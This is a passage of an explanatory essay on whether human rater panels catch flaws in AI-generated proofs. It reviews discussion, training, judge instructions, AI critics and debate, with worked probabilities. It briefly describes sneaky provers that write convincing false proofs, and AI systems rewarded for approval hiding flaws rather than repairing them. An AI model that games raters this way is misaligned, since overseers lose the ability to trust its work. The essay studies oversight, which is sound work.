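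Training for readable solutions also made the helpful prover solve fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes to avoid this by having one model solve the problem and another, the translator, turn the solution into a proof that the verifier can check. A sneaky translator receives the true answer and tries to write a convincing proof of a false one. In the idealised version of this game, the best strategies produce faithful translations and a verifier that accepts correct proofs and rejects incorrect ones.

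*Hard2Verify* gives some reason for optimism about very hard mathematics. When three leading models from 2025 judged the steps of their own solutions, they consistently judged a larger share correctly than they had written correctly. A judge that approved every step would get the same score on both measures, so the models must have rejected more flawed steps than sound ones. But a model can do better at judging steps than at writing them and still miss most of the flaws.

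A developer can also strengthen the incentive for correct work by rewarding the share of raters who approve instead of the majority verdict. In the opening example, 20% of raters approve a step with a visible flaw, 65% approve it if the flaw is hidden, and 90% approve it if the flaw is repaired. Rewarding the share therefore gives repairing the flaw a clearly higher reward than hiding it. A 101-rater majority, however, approves the step with the hidden flaw about 99.9% of the time and the repaired step nearly 100% of the time, so rewarding only its verdict gives the system almost no incentive to choose the repair. Rewarding the share keeps this incentive as long as raters reject the hidden flaw more often than a sound step.

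## Do discussion, critiques and rater training restore detection?

Before they vote, raters who usually miss a kind of flaw could discuss the item, take a short course in reading proofs, work from a list of common errors, or read an AI system's critique. Such help fixes majority approval if it raises the detection rate above one half and keeps the false-alarm rate below one half.

### Discussion

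Discussion has had its most striking success on a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to pick the cards that must be turned over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. Most people choose E alone, or E and 4. The right choice is E and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule. Moshman and Geil (1998), in *Collaborative Reasoning*, gave the task to 32 students working alone and to 20 groups of five or six. Of the individuals, 9% solved it, compared with 75% of the groups.

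Psychologists call this pattern, in which the group adopts the answer of a single member who understands the problem, "truth wins". Laughlin and Ellis (1986) give four conditions for it. The members must share a system of concepts, such as arithmetic, and have enough information to solve the problem. Those who are wrong must be able to recognise a correct solution, and the member who is right must have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

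If one member is enough, and each of $n$ members independently sees an error with probability $d$, the group catches it with probability

$$1-(1-d)^n.$$

This exceeds one half whenever $d$ is above $1-2^{-1/n}$. For a group of five, the threshold is about 13%, far below the 50% that a majority vote requires.

With $d=0.09$, the formula gives 38% to 43% for groups of five or six, well short of 75%. The 9% estimate comes from just three students, so it could be too low. Groups may also find answers that no member had found alone.

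Trouche, Sander and Mercier, in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, tested whether good arguments or confident speakers produce these gains. In their main puzzle, Paul is looking at Linda and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people say it cannot be determined. The correct answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her.

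The table combines people who were right from the start with those who switched to the right answer. It leaves out people who gave the right answer for a bad reason and a few others whose answers were hard to classify.

| Help | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One argument against their own answer | 185 | 10% | 45% |
| One argument for each answer | 55 | 9% | 47% |
| One argument against their own answer, picked at random from those of earlier participants | 103 | 19% | 59% |
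| Discussion in groups of three to five | 87 | 22% | 63% |

Without help, a large panel of these people would almost certainly have been wrong. After they read a single printed argument, the majority would be right in the last two rows but still not in the first two. The argument makes individual raters much more accurate, but it does not always change the majority's verdict.

The arguments rarely misled anyone. None of the 44 people who had solved the puzzle alone gave up the right answer after reading an argument for the wrong one. The researchers also changed the question so that "cannot be determined" became correct and the same argument for "yes" was no longer valid. Only one of the 26 people shown that argument switched. If raters responded to objections this way, sharing objections would raise detection with few extra false alarms.

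Among people who began with the wrong answer, the more confident half were as likely to change their minds as the rest. Eleven of the discussion groups had at least one member who was right beforehand, and all 11 ended with the right answer, although in four of them the most confident member had been wrong. The researchers excluded a twelfth such group, which decided that "married" and "not married" might not cover everyone, such as widowers. Koriat's pairs did worse on misleading questions because the more confident person's answer counted as the pair's answer. They never spoke to each other, so the less confident person could not explain their reasoning as they could in a discussion.

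Hearing others' reasons helps more than seeing how they voted. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found that the counterintuitive answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when people could argue about it. When they could only show each other their answers, it spread little or not at all. Showing raters that "62% have approved this step" is therefore unlikely to help them find an error, and could encourage copying.

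People also learned less from discussion than the group scores would lead one to expect. Trouche and colleagues later gave the students in their discussion groups two new puzzles to solve alone, one with the same logic as the first and one with different logic, and 39% got both right. That is more than the 22% who had solved the first puzzle alone, but still less than half. A developer who runs one discussion session and then returns to separate votes would keep only part of the gain.

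### When one person cannot convince the others

Discussion can't reveal a flaw that nobody sees. In Park and colleagues' study of AI explanations, about 28% of readers probably noticed a missing step. At that rate, 81% of five-reader groups would include someone who noticed it. In the other 19%, everyone would see a sound argument and have little to discuss. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation* concludes that discussion helps most when members have common incentives but disagree.

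Even a member who finds the correct answer may need support from others in the group. Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991), in *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, compared groups of four with sets of four individuals at working out a hidden rule from examples. The groups matched the best individual at rejecting implausible rules, but only the second best at finding the correct one. A lone member with the correct rule might fail to convince the others because several rules can fit the same examples and nobody can prove which is right.

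If two of the five readers had to notice the missing step before the group accepted the objection, the group would catch it only 43% of the time:

$$1-0.72^5-5\times0.28\times0.72^4\approx0.43.$$

Whether discussion raises detection above one half can therefore depend on whether one person can demonstrate the flaw without help. A numerical counterexample can be enough. An objection that a case seems to be missing is harder to settle if the author can reply that the case is trivial, and harder still if checking the reply takes an afternoon.

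Groups can also adopt a confident member's wrong answer. Trouche and colleagues gave ten-year-olds three arithmetic problems with tempting wrong answers. On two of them, 14 of the 15 groups with at least one correct member ended up right. On the third, about a stamp collector's trades, only eight of 13 such groups did, and the most confident child often prevailed. They also describe an earlier experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek in which pairs solved easy mathematical problems. In 12 cases the more confident partner was wrong, and seven of those pairs adopted the wrong answer.

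Discussion sometimes makes a group less accurate. In a study by Levin and Druyan, children of about 13 discussed a problem that depended on the difference between ordinary speed and angular speed, which they had probably never learned. The wrong answer was more common among groups after discussion than among individuals before it. Trouche and colleagues suggest that the wrong answer may have had sensible arguments behind it. Similarly, a plausible defence of a flawed lemma may persuade raters at the limit of their knowledge more easily than a correct objection that uses a concept they lack.

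Niccum (2022) reports a study of demonstrability by Nate Meikle, a business researcher, who points out that people at work may care more about pleasing their boss than about getting the right answer. Raters whose pay depends on agreeing with colleagues have a similar reason to keep quiet. Discussion also fails, even among honest experts, when an argument is so obfuscated that nobody can locate the false step.

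### Training and instructions

A developer could instead try to get more raters to see the flaw in the first place. Hodds, Alcock and Inglis, in *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension*, taught mathematics students to explain each line of a proof using earlier lines or facts they already knew. In the first experiment, 38 students spent about 20 minutes on the training while another 38 read about the history of right-angled triangles. Everyone then commented on a proof line by line. The trained students gave about twice as many real explanations (11.5 versus 5.8) and scored 18.2 out of 28 on a comprehension test, compared with 14.2 for the other group.

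That is a difference of 0.95 standard deviations, which is very large for such short training. The effect was smaller in ordinary lectures, where students had 15 minutes with a booklet. It was 0.41 standard deviations immediately afterwards and 0.35 after 20 days. Eye tracking in another experiment showed that trained students shifted their gaze between the lines of a proof more often, as mathematicians do.

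These tests measured how well students understood proofs, not whether they caught flawed ones, so the study gives no detection or false-alarm rates. A rough calculation suggests that these rates are worth measuring. In the earlier study, 39% of the 18 Loughborough students rejected the argument that proved the converse. If training improved their ability to detect that flaw by 0.35 standard deviations on a normal curve, the rate would rise to about 53%, and a shift of 0.95 would raise it to 75%. Even the smaller shift would change a very large panel's majority verdict from accepting the argument to rejecting it, though only because the students' initial rejection rate was fairly close to one half.

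The gain might be smaller for detecting flaws. People who practise explaining why a line follows may also get better at inventing reasons for lines that don't, as the professors and AI judges sometimes did. A version for raters should probably ask them to state the reason and then look for a case where it fails.

Adding explanations to the proof itself has worked less well. Hodds and colleagues describe an earlier study of electronic proofs with highlighted lines and recorded commentary. Students who used them retained less than students who read the plain text for the same time, perhaps because they had less need to work out the reasons themselves. Polished AI commentary beside a proof could have the same effect on raters.

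Instructions can make a large difference to AI judges. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park and colleagues had a model judge check the same kinds of reasoning under three sets of instructions. Under the generic set, the judge only had to say whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The second set defined omissions, contradictions and hallucinations, and the judge had to say which, if any, was present. Under the third, the judge also had to check whether a necessary premise was missing.

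| Instructions | Clean chains flagged | Omissions detected | Contradictions detected | Hallucinations detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
| Error types defined | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Aimed at omissions | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

Defining the error types raised detection of omissions by 48 points with no increase in false alarms. A majority of judges with these rates would usually approve a chain with an omission under the generic instructions and reject it under the second set. Under the third set, detection is higher, but the majority would reject a clean chain about half the time.

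The third set also made the judge worse at telling omissions from clean chains. A standard measure of discrimination converts both rates to positions on a normal curve and subtracts:

$$z(d)-z(f),$$

where $z$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The result is about 0.35 for the generic instructions, 1.65 when the error types are defined, and 1.28 when the judge looks especially for omissions. Naming the error types helped the judge see omissions. Pressing it to look for them mostly made it readier to object, and a higher quota of rejections would only partly correct for this.

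Asking the same question repeatedly did not catch most omissions. In a separate test, Park and colleagues ran a judge five times on each of 50 chains with omissions. It flagged 28.4% of them on an average run, but missed 58% in all five runs. If every omission had the same 28.4% chance of being flagged on each run, the judge would have missed only about 19% all five times.

The second set of instructions used the same three categories that the researchers had used to create the errors, an advantage that a developer may lack. Park and colleagues call this a circularity, because the checks work best for errors that someone already suspects. Nobody has yet tried the instructions on people. Definitions would be easy to add to a rating form, and a developer could measure their effect with seeded items, including some with flaws that fit none of the definitions.

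Readers also reported errors more often when the AI explanations used hedged language (50% of readers) than when they used neutral (47%) or confident language (41%). These figures combine clean and flawed reasoning chains, so some of the extra reports were probably false alarms. Still, removing phrases such as "it is evident that" before a vote would take almost no effort.

### Critiques and debate

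An AI system can point raters to a particular error instead of telling them what to look for. OpenAI trained CriticGPT to do this for computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) inserted bugs into programs. Paid human reviewers caught about 25% of them, while CriticGPT caught about 85%. CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

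On these bugs, a majority of unaided reviewers would approve the faulty program, and a majority of reviewers with CriticGPT would probably reject it. The effect on sound programs is less certain, because a reviewer whose review includes an invented bug might still vote to approve. Code also suits this kind of help unusually well, since a reviewer can often run the program to test a critique.

Debate can help judges too. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), AI systems debated two possible answers to questions about long passages that the judges couldn't see. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help and 88% after a debate. For weaker AI judges, accuracy rose from 48% to 76%. Suppose a developer treated the choice between two answers as a vote on one of them. If judges did equally well on right and wrong answers, debate would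 raise the human detection rate from 60% to 88% and lower the false-alarm rate from 40% to 12%. Only the AI judges' average accuracy went from below 50% to above it.

In two earlier studies, from 2022, Parrish and colleagues gave people limited time to consult the passage, along with arguments written by other people for a right and a wrong answer. The arguments didn't improve accuracy, and neither did a second round with rebuttals. The later study's better debaters may explain part of the difference in results. Its judges also had no passage, so every genuine quotation gave them new information. Someone checking a proof already has the whole text, so the negative result is more relevant to raters than its age suggests.

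*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people with strong prior beliefs, who judged claims about COVID-19 after hearing either two opposing AI advisers or one adviser arguing for a single side. Debate raised accuracy by about 10 points overall compared with one adviser. The gain was about 15 points for people with mainstream beliefs but only about 5 for sceptics, who were more likely to misjudge the claims at the start. This is worrying for majority approval because the raters who most needed correcting improved the least.

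The kind of help raters get also matters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) studied people who checked factual claims with an AI assistant. The assistant improved their accuracy, but they relied on it too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when they saw only the search results and evidence. For proofs, the equivalent might be a counterexample or the exact statement of a theorem, without the critic's opinion of the step.

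*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReasonDiag, a tool that flags suspect steps in long chains of AI reasoning and draws lines from each one to the steps it depends on. It checks facts with web searches and logic with a formal solver. On 13 long solutions, it found 80% of the faulty sentences, but only 31% of its flags were correct. GPT-5 with a simpler prompt found 66% of the faulty sentences, and 43% of its flags were correct.

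Sixteen people tried ReasonDiag and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. Chen and colleagues did not measure how many errors they found with or without the tool, so we can't tell from the ratings whether it would change a majority's verdict. A tool that highlights many steps in red may feel helpful even when most of the highlights are wrong. A proper test would give two groups of raters the same sound and flawed items, with critiques for only one group, and report both error rates for each kind of flaw.

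### The cost of shared help

When every rater reads the same critique, they also share its mistakes. Suppose a tool flags a flawed step with probability $c$. Each rater then rejects the step with probability $d_1$ if the tool flagged it and $d_0$ if it didn't. A single rater's detection rate is

$$c\,d_1+(1-c)\,d_0,$$

but if $d_1$ is above one half and $d_0$ is below it, the detection rate of a very large panel is simply $c$.

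With $c=0.8$, $d_1=0.7$ and $d_0=0.2$, each rater catches 60% of the flaws and a very large panel catches 80%. A panel of 101 independent raters at the same 60% rate would catch 98%. The shared tool still helps a lot if unaided raters catch only 40%, since a large panel of them would catch almost nothing. But once the panel reaches 80%, a better tool or a second, different one will raise detection more than another hundred raters.

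A majority vote can still filter out some of the tool's false alarms. If a false flag persuades 30% of raters to reject a sound step, a large panel will still approve the step, but if it persuades 60%, the panel will reject it. Training a critic to persuade raters could therefore raise the panel's false-alarm rate, much as training a system for approval can lower the panel's detection rate.

Discussion has a similar drawback, because a group of five that reaches a consensus in effect casts one vote. If 39% of readers voting separately would report a missing step, a majority of 105 readers would report it only about 1% of the time. The same readers could instead form 21 groups of five, with one vote per group. If one person who notices the omission can convince the rest of the group, each group catches it 81% of the time and a majority of groups is almost certain to report it. If it takes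 two people, each group catches it 43% of the time and a majority reports it about a quarter of the time. In both cases, the improvement in detection outweighs the loss of four fifths of the votes.

The same groups could reject clean chains if false objections persuaded them as easily as true ones. When 15.5% of readers report an error in a clean chain, a group of five contains at least one such reader about 57% of the time. Trouche and colleagues' participants were good at resisting bad arguments, but the puzzles had short, decisive solutions. For longer reasoning, a developer should record each rater's private verdict before the discussion and compare it with the group's verdict on seeded items, including sound ones.
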